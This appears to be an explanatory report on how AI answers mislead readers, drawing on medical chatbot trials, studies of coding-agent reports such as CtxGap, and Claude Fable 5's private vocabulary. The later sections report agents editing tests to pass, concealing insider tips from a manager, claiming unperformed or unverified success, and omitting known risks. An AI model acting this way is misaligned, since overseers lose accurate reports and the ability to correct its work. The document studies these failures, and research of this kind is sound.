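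The sentence "The drug reduces relapse" is inaccurate when used to describe people the trial left out, or to promise an individual an effect that the trial showed only on average. The conversation around it can make it inaccurate even if the wording stays the same. If a 15-year-old asks "Will it help me?" and the model replies with that sentence, the answer amounts to a claim about teenagers, which the trial doesn't support.

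If the person asking is instead a 45-year-old who has recovered on the drug, the sentence is true and relevant, but they may still take it as a guarantee and ignore the early signs of a relapse. Saying "About one in five people who stay on it still relapse within a year, compared with two in five who stop" would prevent that mistake.

ChatGPT-5 tended to choose wording that invites a wrong conclusion. Peters and colleagues asked which of four sentences best reported a moderately strong finding. Only 6% of people chose "XYZ is an effective treatment", but ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time. One of its answers included the argument that hedging "can dilute the message" for people who aren't experts. This argument addresses how easily readers would follow the sentence, but not what they would wrongly conclude from it.

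### The disappearing "I am not a doctor"

General disclaimers have become rarer in models' medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave models from several years 500 common medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, and searched the answers for statements that the model is not a medical professional or is not qualified to give medical advice. For the written questions, the share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

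The starting figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be just as serious. For images, the paper reports that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't match its own results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, which puts the average for the four models from 2025 at about 10%.

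Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, but Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did, in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They gave 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms to four models from 2024 and 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers still recommended seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms got worse. Such questions are more likely to prompt that advice than questions about drug interactions.

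How often models include disclaimers also depends on the kind of task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a test of newer models on low back pain, found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images. The disclaimer that has become rare is mainly "I am not a doctor". It describes the model's qualifications, so it would not have helped the patient who asked about relapse and needed to know how often the drug fails.

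### Warnings that everyone gets

Evidence is mixed on whether adding general warnings helps. Reis and colleagues cite Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025), *Always Check Important Information!*, as a sign that disclaimers alone may do little to change how people see AI-written text or what they do. They also cite an experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. Labels that only identify a text as AI-generated also seem weak, given what Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*.

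One reason may be that a warning that appears everywhere carries little information. How much a reader learns from it depends on how much more often it appears when there is something to worry about:

likelihood ratio = P(warning | serious problem) / P(warning | minor problem)

All but 30 of the 908 answers that Reis and colleagues examined told the patient to see a professional. Even if all 30 exceptions were about minor problems, 90% of the answers about minor problems still gave this advice. Answers about more serious problems could then give it at most 1 / 0.90, or about 1.1, times as often, so patients learn almost nothing about how serious their symptoms are from being told to see a professional. Advice to seek help urgently is more informative, because it appeared in only 5% of the answers about minor problems and became more common as the symptoms became more serious.

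General warnings may also hide the caveat that matters. Suppose the answer about relapse says that the model is an AI, that results vary, that the patient should consult a doctor, and that one in five people relapse despite the drug. Someone who has learned to skip the first three statements may skip the fourth too. The studies of disclaimers described here did not test this, but people do object to uninformative hedges. One participant in the study of generics said of a finding worded with "might" that it "doesn't need any study at all to say that". The wording "This study suggests" was much more popular, perhaps because it identifies the source of the claim.

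### When a reader needs a caveat

A caveat is worth including if it prevents enough harm to justify the reader's time:

[P(F | no caveat) − P(F | caveat)] · harm > cost of reading

Here F is a particular false belief that the reader might form, and the harm is how much worse off they would be if they acted on it. For example, varenicline is not approved for people under 18. The 40-year-old office manager does not need this caveat, because leaving it out would not give them a false belief about their own options. The 16-year-old novice does need it, because without it they might well think the drug is an option for them.

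The formula also shows why "I am not a doctor" is a poor substitute. The harm may be large, but the sentence hardly changes the chance that the teenager will misunderstand who can take the drug. Adding the two words "for adults" to "varenicline roughly doubles quit rates" lowers that chance much more, and it works even when the model doesn't know the reader's age.

Some caveats take more than two words, and no answer can include every caveat. To choose which to include, a model has to estimate what this reader would believe without each one. The reader's claimed expertise is a rough guide at best. A lung specialist may not need an explanation of how varenicline works but may still need to hear that it is worth trying. Evidence about what people believe after reading medical answers would be a better guide, but the studies of summaries and disclaimers did not collect it.

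## What members of the public took from medical chatbots' answers

To find out what lay people conclude from a chatbot's medical answers, researchers have to ask them afterwards. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that did this with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read a description of a patient, imagined being that patient and decided what to do. Some used a language model to help them, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

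### Ten patients and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering for each scenario. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to mention.

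Bean's team randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or the control group, and collected 600 responses from each group, at most two per person. Participants could chat with the model for as long as they liked. They then chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed every condition they considered relevant to that choice. Participants' lists counted as correct if they included at least one condition from the doctors' list.

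The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named a relevant condition on its own and in chats with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named a relevant condition, in chats | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

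People using these models did much worse than the models alone. At most 34.5% of their responses named a relevant condition, and at most 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, or at most about 48% of responses. Using a chatbot therefore left people with a poorer idea of what was wrong but didn't make their decisions worse. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

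These outcomes don't always reveal a false belief. Someone who names no relevant condition may not know what is wrong. Choosing to stay at home with a brain haemorrhage is a clearer sign of a false belief, because few people would do so unless they thought it was safe. Participants also seem not to have noticed how little the chatbot helped. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

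### Two descriptions of the same headache

Two participants with the haemorrhage scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes part of their messages. One described "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o replied that this might be a migraine or a tension headache. It recommended resting in a dark, quiet room, drinking fluids, taking painkillers, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. The other participant wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room.

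"Suddenly" is an important medical clue, because a severe headache that comes on within seconds or minutes is the classic sign of this kind of bleed. The first participant left the word out, presumably without knowing that it mattered. Bean and colleagues nevertheless present this as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to very similar messages, and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* also describes the difference in wording as small.

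A doctor would have asked how the headache began. GPT-4o instead gave advice that made sense only if a patient whose headache came on suddenly would have said so. The user in the migration example made the same kind of inference from the agent's silence. Such inferences work only if the speaker knows which facts are important, which most patients don't.

The advice was poor even for the symptoms the participant did mention, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be signs of meningitis. The case is therefore not a clean example of an accurate answer that misleads. The word "might" makes the reply hard to call false, but a reader would naturally conclude that resting at home was safe.

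Other participants left out even more. In a chat about gallstones, one didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion or reflux, according to AAP's *Not a real doctor, AI struggles to treat human patients*. Models also seem to be bad at detecting such gaps. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study in which a model with the full history identified in 5.2% of cases that it couldn't yet reach a decision. With 20% of the history, the figure rose to only 13.8%.

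### Where the right answer was lost

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases alone and in an average of 68.6% of chats, while participants did so in at most 34.5% of their final answers. The total loss therefore has two parts:

94.9 − 34.5 = (94.9 − 68.6) + (68.6 − 34.5)

60.4 points = 26.3 points + 34.1 points

About 26 points of the drop came before the model had named a relevant condition, and at least 34 came afterwards. The data don't support attributing the first part entirely to patients' incomplete descriptions and the second entirely to their misreading of correct answers.

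The models contributed to the first part too. In one chat, the model focused almost entirely on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario. In two others, it began with a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which made the model less likely to list the alternatives.

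Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the chats, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in seven of those chats, but never did in the other nine, which make up 30% of the sample. Because the sample is small, this is only a rough estimate of how often people leave things out. It also can't be read as the share of failures caused by missing information, because the researchers don't report how many of those nine chats ended in a wrong answer.

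Participants who didn't list a correct suggestion could have overlooked it, misunderstood it, disbelieved it, or understood it and still not considered it relevant. The models usually suggested more than one condition, with an average of 2.21 per chat, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were barely better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

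These lists come closest to the failure in the migration example. A model can truthfully say that the pain might come from gallstones, a muscle strain or indigestion, and the reader can still end up convinced that it is indigestion. In at least about half of the chats in which a model named a relevant condition, the participant didn't name one afterwards. A doctor would know which possibilities on the list to take seriously, but a lay reader needs an explanation of how to tell them apart.

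Further questions to both the participants and the model would have made the causes much easier to separate. Asking participants what the chatbot had suggested and what they thought the medical problem was would show whether they had missed the correct suggestion or rejected it. Asking the model what the participant would probably conclude from its answer would show whether it could have predicted the mistake. Without the model's prediction, the trial can show that people failed to benefit from correct answers, but not that weak listener modelling was the reason.

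### Why simulated patients did better

Trials with more than a thousand people are slow and expensive, so developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions or simulated patients. Neither method predicted the results of this trial. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20% in the trial.

Bean's team had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 chats. They told it that it had no medical knowledge and should describe its symptoms in simple language. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the real participants' rates.

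The simulated patients also differed from people in which scenarios they did poorly on. For naming conditions, their scores on a scenario had no detectable relationship to people's scores. For choosing the level of care, people scored only two to three points higher on a scenario where the simulated patients scored ten points higher. The simulated patients also behaved almost identically to one another. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

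The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o couldn't avoid using its medical knowledge. A model with that knowledge will tend to mention an important symptom such as a sudden headache, and will pick out the most plausible diagnosis in a list. GPT-5 had the same difficulty when Li and colleagues told it to answer as a weak student. One model with one set of instructions also can't reproduce the variety of a thousand people, some of whom ask about stress, hold back symptoms to test the chatbot, or trust it because it sounds confident.

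Even so, the simulated patients scored 34 points below the models alone, so lay people's mistakes may not explain the whole gap between the models' performance and their users'. Some of the gap may come from splitting the task between one party with the facts and another with the knowledge to interpret them. The instruction to play an ignorant patient could also have lowered the score.

The results also count against relying on a second copy of a model to check a coding agent's report by playing its reader.

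### The confidence that readers infer

One participant explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether such impressions are reliable. They showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. This measured readers' beliefs directly, and the researchers could compare those beliefs with whether the answer was correct and with the model's own confidence.

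The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. For trivia questions, they used the probability it assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was right. Readers saw none of these numbers. In an illustration in the paper, the model assigns its answer a 46% chance of being correct, while the reader puts the chance at 95%.

The researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated how far confidence departed from accuracy:

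calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) · |average confidenceₘ − share correctₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total number of answers. If readers' average confidence in a group of answers is 90% but only 60% of the answers are correct, that group has an error of 0.30. The table also shows how often readers gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

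| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Correct answer rated higher: model | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Correct answer rated higher: readers of ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
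| Correct answer rated higher: readers, wording matched | 69% | 65% | 69% |

Readers generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, and could hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones. The choice of questions probably exaggerates their overconfidence. To cover every level of confidence, the researchers included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger set of trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those that readers saw. A reader who sensibly expected its usual accuracy would therefore look overconfident in this study. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers were so poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

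In a second experiment, people read long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words), or only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at spotting wrong ones. An agent that writes longer reports to avoid omitting things could have the same effect on its readers.

The second experiment also varied the opening words, such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", and readers adjusted their confidence accordingly. The improvements in the table come from keeping only the ratings where this wording happened to match the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs for "sure" and "not sure" that worked best on the same data, which makes the improvements look larger. With GPT-3.5, the readers' average calibration error across all cut-offs was 0.203, still lower than with ordinary explanations.

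Judging more accurately how far to trust the model's answers did not help people with the multiple-choice questions, because they rarely knew enough to improve on the model's choice. A patient has more to gain from knowing when to doubt an answer, since they can call a doctor.

Failing to allow for what readers know is only one possible reason the explanations sounded too confident. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences rewards detailed, convincing answers, or that a model that has given an answer then justifies it. Their instructions may also have contributed, because they gave the model its chosen answer and asked for an explanation but not a confidence level. The confidence figure never appeared in the model's context, so an explanation that omits it can be sincere in the narrow sense used here and still give readers a false belief about how far to trust the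 answer.

### Studies with newer models

All of these models are long out of date. Newer ones give better medical answers when tested alone, though *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 still underestimated the urgency of some respiratory problems. It is unclear whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed, because most later studies did not measure what people concluded.

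Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registered trial with 6,360 participants that finished in July 2025, is the closest successor to the study by Bean's team. According to the trial listing on Syfrah, participants read one of 48 cases, list up to three possible causes and choose a level of care. They then look the case up with DeepSeek or a search engine and revise their answers. Bean's team recorded only final answers, whereas this design can show which beliefs changed after someone used the chatbot and whether they improved.

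Other researchers have tried having chatbots ask patients for more information. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker, some of which were instructed to ask follow-up questions, to test whether such questions would make the correct diagnosis more likely to appear among the system's top five. The questions could help when patients describe their symptoms incompletely, but a correct diagnosis on the list is only useful if the patient recognises it. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that people rated an assistant that first asked about their situation as more helpful and relevant, and valued its questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns.

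Tests without real users can easily miss this part of the conversation. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, OpenAI's health chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test required the chatbot to pick a lettered option and barred it from asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes checking whether assistants ask the key questions before giving advice.

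*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, a trial published in October 2026, did collect users' opinions. It offered 5,960 US adults either a basic chatbot or one of two assistants that guided them step by step in preparing for a doctor's appointment. People who used the guided assistants more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated those conversations as more comprehensive. But feeling prepared is weak evidence of understanding, as the overconfident listeners in the experiment with ambiguous Mandarin phrases showed.

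## CtxGap: what coding agents know and their reports leave out

Most people who give programming work to an agent don't read the full record of what it did, so they depend on its reports much as patients depend on a chatbot's answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much of that record a reader can recover from the reports alone. Their study, CtxGap, closely resembles the migration example because the agents did real programming work and wrote their reports without knowing which facts anyone would later ask about.

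### Turning the agent's record into questions

The agents worked on 37 real bugs in open-source Python projects. For each bug, the user gave four instructions in turn: investigate it, fix it, run the tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. After each instruction, the researchers saved the agent's full record, including its tool results and reasoning.

A language model, HY4-preview, then extracted individual facts from the record, such as a failed test or an unresolved risk, and rated their importance. It turned a sample of the more important ones into questions with reference answers. Acting as an "observer", the same model answered each question three times from the user's instructions and the agent's reports, and three times from the full record. A separate call to the model graded the answers. Partly correct answers earned half a mark, and wrong answers and "unknown"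 earned nothing. The observer is the same both times, so the difference between its scores comes from what it had to read:

gap = accuracy from the full record − accuracy from the reports

40.7 points = 92.7% − 52.0%

These figures cover 4,799 questions, weighted so that each kind of fact counts in proportion to how often it occurred. Xu and colleagues dropped another 56 questions, mostly because the observer could not answer them even from the full record. Dropping them raised the gap by about half a point.

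Some gap is unavoidable, since the reports averaged about 6,600 characters and the full records about 167,000. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found similar compression in 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. The typical session contained 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and the typical final report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Users wouldn't want a report to list every action, so this share alone doesn't show that they missed anything they needed.

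Xu and colleagues had two models judge whether a supervisor would find each of 200 facts useful. On the 125 scored questions that both models considered useful, the observer answered 55.3% correctly from the reports and 91.4% from the full record. The gap was still 36.9 points on 74 questions that the models judged not to depend on exact file names or commands.

The result also held when a different model, DeepSeek's v4-flash, repeated the whole measurement on the same records, from extracting facts to grading answers. The gap was then 39.8 points. The 37 tasks were not a random sample and included relatively few hard ones. On 39 other tasks, the gap was 46.2 points, so the main figure may be somewhat low.

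### What agents answer when someone asks

Xu and colleagues also put the questions to the agents. They questioned a copy of each session, so that the questions could not affect the work, and the copy answered without tools. The agents got 93.6% right. They therefore still had access to most of what their reports left out, and forgetting cannot explain the omissions.

The agents in CtxGap usually gave the missing fact when asked, as a sincere agent would. This suggests that they had omitted it without trying to conceal it, since an agent that is hiding something has a reason to go on hiding it. In an example from *When Agents Collude* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B plays a trader who acts on a secret tip about a merger. In its private reasoning, it writes that it is "vital" to avoid mentioning the message with the tip. When the manager later asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand, it replies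 that it relied only on public data.

The evidence falls short of proof, partly because the questions were so specific. Asking why a certain risk is wider than the agent first thought shows that the questioner already knows about it, so an agent with something to hide would gain little by staying silent. A user who has never heard of the risk can't ask that question. The score is also an average over thousands of facts, most of which no agent would have a reason to hide, so a few deliberate omissions would barely change it.

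*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) shows that an agent's silence about a fact it knows is not always innocent. Ozer and Nti gave agents small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions. In one task, the instructions said to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test required the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek models cheated in 65% to 86% of attempts, by editing the test or by writing code to satisfy it. They clearly disclosed the conflict in only 27% of cases, although they recognised it in their reasoning in 95%. An agent that stayed silent might still admit the conflict if asked, so such an admission doesn't show that the earlier silence was innocent.

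Even if the omissions in CtxGap were innocent, the agents may not have misjudged the reader. Xu and colleagues asked the agents what had happened, but not what the user knew about it, so the answers don't show whether the agents were wrong about what the user knew or were right but didn't use that knowledge. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further agents departed from their stated plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the work. This suggests another possible cause, because an agent that bases its report on its plan would leave out any departures from it, no matter who was reading. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution that this pattern does not show intent.

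### The Django case

One of the bugs was in Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Django uses a secret key to check that a login is still valid. Zarowny reported in *SECRET_KEY_FALLBACKS is not used for sessions* that replacing the key seemed to have logged out everyone on a site, even though the old key was on a list of fallbacks. The fix made Django try the old keys too when a login failed the check.

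The agent realised that the new code called a function that might be missing on sites that define their own type of user account. On such a site, a failed check could produce a server error instead of logging the person out. The agent also worked out that this could happen both after the secret key was replaced and when someone changed their password and then used the site from another device.

The agent's reports never conveyed this condition, even though the user's last instruction was to assess the remaining risk. When the observer had only the reports, it gave one wrong answer and two answers of "unknown". With the full record, it was right all three times. Someone who took the risk assessment to be complete could conclude that password changes were safe and release the fix. Xu and colleagues do not claim that anyone did, since no human supervisor took part.

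The score measures how much information is missing, not how much harm its absence could do, so it counts less important omissions in the same way. In a task on pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, the agent temporarily undid its own changes to see how the tests behaved without them. Its command crashed before any test ran, so it restored its work and tried again successfully. The reports gave only the final results, and the observer again answered one question wrong and two with "unknown". A user needs the warning about server errors but not an account of the crashed command.

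### Mentioned without enough detail

Some of the lost facts did appear in the reports. Two people examined a sample of 195 lost facts and judged whether the report mentioned each one and whether it contained enough information to answer the question. The table shows how much of the total loss each person's judgments placed in each group.

| What the report contained | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
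| A mention, but not enough detail | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| No mention | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Enough detail, but the observer still failed | 2.5% | 3.7% |

Both people found insufficient mentions to be the largest group, but the sample is too small to establish that they caused more than half of the loss. In one case, the report mentioned a test with a fake version of a database program. The agent had written two test scripts with different purposes, and answering the question required their names and what each one did.

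Xu and colleagues then tested what would help with 99 of these facts. Adding another brief mention to the report made no detectable difference to the observers' scores (−0.2 points). Adding evidence from the agent's record raised scores by 18.9 points compared with the brief mention. The researchers chose this evidence knowing the answer, and some of it contained much of the answer's wording. Without the 11 facts with the most overlap, the improvement was 13.8 points.

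The migration agent could make the same mistake by writing "I ran the script on the configured database". The report would pass a checklist item on whether it mentions the database, but the user would still think of the live database. Extra detail also has to be in words the reader understands, and Claude Fable 5's reports had a problem with this.

### Successful repairs and the terminal

Agents' reports were incomplete even when their repairs worked. Of the 37 final repairs, 30 passed tests that the agents had never seen, but the gap at the end of those tasks was still 34.8 points (91.9% from the full record and 57.1% from the reports). The reports fell short in 28 of the 30. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly found that reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

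Users who want more detail than the reports give can scroll back through the terminal, the window that shows the agent at work. The next table gives the observer's score for different amounts of reading.

| What the observer read | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
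| Full record without the agent's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

Reading the terminal closes about half of the gap but means reading almost four times as much text. The rest of the gap remains partly because the terminal shortens or hides long outputs. Adding the agent's private reasoning to the rest of the record gains only 3.7 points, so most of the missing information is available without it.

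A model reads everything it receives, but a person may scroll past it. The terminal's 73.6% therefore measures what is available and is weak evidence of what users take in. The 23.9% for the latest report may better represent a user who steps away and then reads only the last message.

### Natural and targeted rewrites

To test whether better reports must be longer, Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reports from the full record at about the same total length. In their experiments, a "natural" report came from a plain request to summarise progress, and a "targeted" one from instructions to prioritise the kinds of fact that reports on other tasks had most often left out: failures, technical findings, progress and the state of the software environment.

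Scores rose from 67.2% for the original reports to 75.5% for natural rewrites and 75.7% for targeted ones. (The 67.2% is not comparable with the 52.0% in the main measurement because this experiment used a different selection of material.) Evidently, some of the text in the original reports was less informative than what replaced it. The gain doesn't show that an agent would improve this much by itself, because the rewriting model could look back over the completed work and only had to report on it.

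The two rewrites differed by 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. This rules out a large benefit from the list of priorities in this setting, but not a small one. This may be because a model that rereads the whole record already picks out most of what is on the list. When the researchers instead kept the original reports and added a summary, targeted summaries scored 2.4 points higher than natural ones of similar length.

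Neither kind of rewrite tests listener modelling. A list of commonly lost facts is the same for every reader, but the migration agent needed to consider what this user had already seen. A third version, written with an estimate of the user's knowledge, would have tested this more directly.

### Ignorance or a false belief

An answer of "unknown" shows that the observer lacks a fact, not that it believes something false. Wrong answers are closer to false beliefs, but the observer gave them for only 213 of the 1,974 lost facts (10.8%). For 171 of those 213, the reports had not conveyed the fact, so the observer seems to have filled the gap with something plausible, as Gina did when she concluded that Anna had got through her workouts with music.

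The true share for human readers could be higher or lower. A model that has to answer a question may guess where a person would admit to not knowing. But the observer can also tell from the question that there is something to know, while the user in the migration example gets no such warning.

The study also doesn't show what people would do with the missing facts. In a simulation, a model acting as supervisor wrote the agent's next instruction. Adding a missing fact to the reports changed that instruction 18.9 percentage points more often than adding a fact the supervisor could already have known. But only one of the seven instructions the researchers checked by hand clearly addressed the added fact.

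*Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an omission affects a customer's decision. The customer wants to return some items and cancel a garden hose that is part of a pending order, but the shop's system can cancel only whole orders. One version of the agent explains this, and the customer decides to keep the order. Another version, which has to write out private thoughts before each step, asks the customer to confirm the cancellation of "the pending garden hose order" without mentioning the rule. The customer agrees, apparently expecting to lose only the hose. Both the agent and the customer were language models, so the case illustrates how the failure can happen but not how often people would be misled.

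### Unfaithful work reports

Some reports mislead because what they say is wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) studied claims that an agent's own records contradicted or did not support. It first examined 339 claims from real sessions in which a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. In a separate sample of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

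One agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" after sending off a fix. It relied on a health check of an older version, and the new version had not yet started. In the migration story, too, the success was on the wrong copy of the software, but that agent's report was true.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that agents blocked by an obstacle such as a missing file sometimes did not disclose the failure, and sometimes claimed to have completed operations they had not performed.

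Yang and colleagues built a detector that finds false statements of this kind by comparing each claim with the log. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and about one in eleven of its alerts was a false alarm. But it checks only the claims in a report, so it is not designed to detect omissions like those in the migration report and the Django case.

Training agents to avoid false claims could make omissions more common. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluation that penalises only false claims rewards an agent for saying less. They recommend that a correction keep what the evidence supports and state what is still unverified. In one of their cases, an agent had tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that it should start normally. It froze on the user's next attempt. To be accurate, the agent should have reported that the test with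 the stand-in succeeded and that nobody had yet tried the real program. For the migration, an accurate report would be "The script finished without errors on the test copy. I haven't run it on the live database."

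## Claude Fable 5 reports written in terms the user never saw

A report can include a fact and still mislead because of how it words that fact. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, can work on a task for hours or days with nobody watching. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide for developers from the same month, warns that after many tool calls the model can write text that is hard to follow. It may use chains of arrows instead of sentences, go deep into technical detail, or make "references to thinking the user never saw".

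### How a private vocabulary builds up

An agent on a long task often has to refer to things that have no name yet, such as the second of three possible repairs. It can give the repair a short label in its reasoning and use that label from then on. The definition stays in the model's context, so the model can look it up. Two people who work together also shorten their names for things, but both hear the full description first, while Fable 5's users don't see it. According to Anthropic, developers can get the model's thinking only as a summary, and asking the model to copy its reasoning into its answer may trigger a refusal.

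Suppose the migration agent works overnight. It looks for orders whose customers no longer exist and calls this "the orphan pass". It considers three ways to repair those orders and labels them R1, R2 and R3. It calls the database at the address in the settings "the target". In the morning, the user reads:

> Orphan pass → 3 FK fails → R2. Target migrated clean, counts match as shown above.

A clearer report would be:

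> The migration script finished without errors on the test copy of the customer database. Three orders belonged to customers who no longer exist, so I attached them to a placeholder customer before running the script. The test copy still has the same number of orders. I haven't run the script on the live database. Should I do that next?

The user has never seen the terms "orphan pass" and "R2" and will realise that they need explaining. But "target" is an ordinary word. The sentence is true in the agent's sense of it, but the user wanted to change the live database, so they take "target" to mean that database and see no reason to ask.

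Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, contains an extreme example of a private vocabulary. Near the end of training, the model's reasoning about a card puzzle started out readable, but in most long attempts it gradually became incomprehensible and filled with invented terms, hyphens and skull emojis. One term, "9♥-window", seems to mean the part of the game when the nine of hearts takes up a spare space.

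Anthropic found illegible reasoning in only a few training environments, and the model typically returned to more normal language shortly before calling a tool or answering a person. It therefore usually keeps the wording of its reasoning out of its messages. When it switches back, it may most easily overlook labels that look like ordinary English.

Very long sessions could make the problem worse, because developers often replace the earlier conversation with a summary that the model writes. Anthropic's suggested summary instruction for the next version, Fable 5.1, requires exact names but lets the model condense its own explanations. A summary could therefore keep a label but omit its definition, or any record of whether the user had seen the label, though Anthropic does not report that this happens.

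### What the recommended instruction corrects

To make reports easier to read, Anthropic recommends an instruction that allows shorthand between tool calls but not in the final message. Most of the instruction corrects wrong assumptions the model might make about the reader.

| What the model should do | Assumption this corrects |
|---|---|
| Treat the final message as the user's "first look at any of it" | The user watched the work |
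| Leave working vocabulary behind or introduce it again | The user knows the labels |
| Explain each file, commit or setting in a plain clause of its own | The user recognises the name and knows why it matters |
| Open with what happened or what the model found | The user already knows the outcome |
| Explain anything it needs from the user as if it were new | The user remembers the open questions |
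| Choose clear over short when it can't have both | The user can fill in the missing words |

In the overnight example, the rule about vocabulary should remove "orphan pass" and "R2", but it might not remove "target", because the agent would first have to recognise an ordinary word as one of its own labels. The agent could also open with the outcome and still not mention the test copy, since "The migration finished without errors" is an outcome too.

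Anthropic's guide also gives a more helpful instruction, which is to shorten reports by leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, rather than by compressing the sentences. The name of the database clearly belongs in the report under this test, because the user would release the new software if the live database had changed and hold it back otherwise. But applying the test requires the agent to predict what the user will do after reading the report, which depends on what the user already believes.

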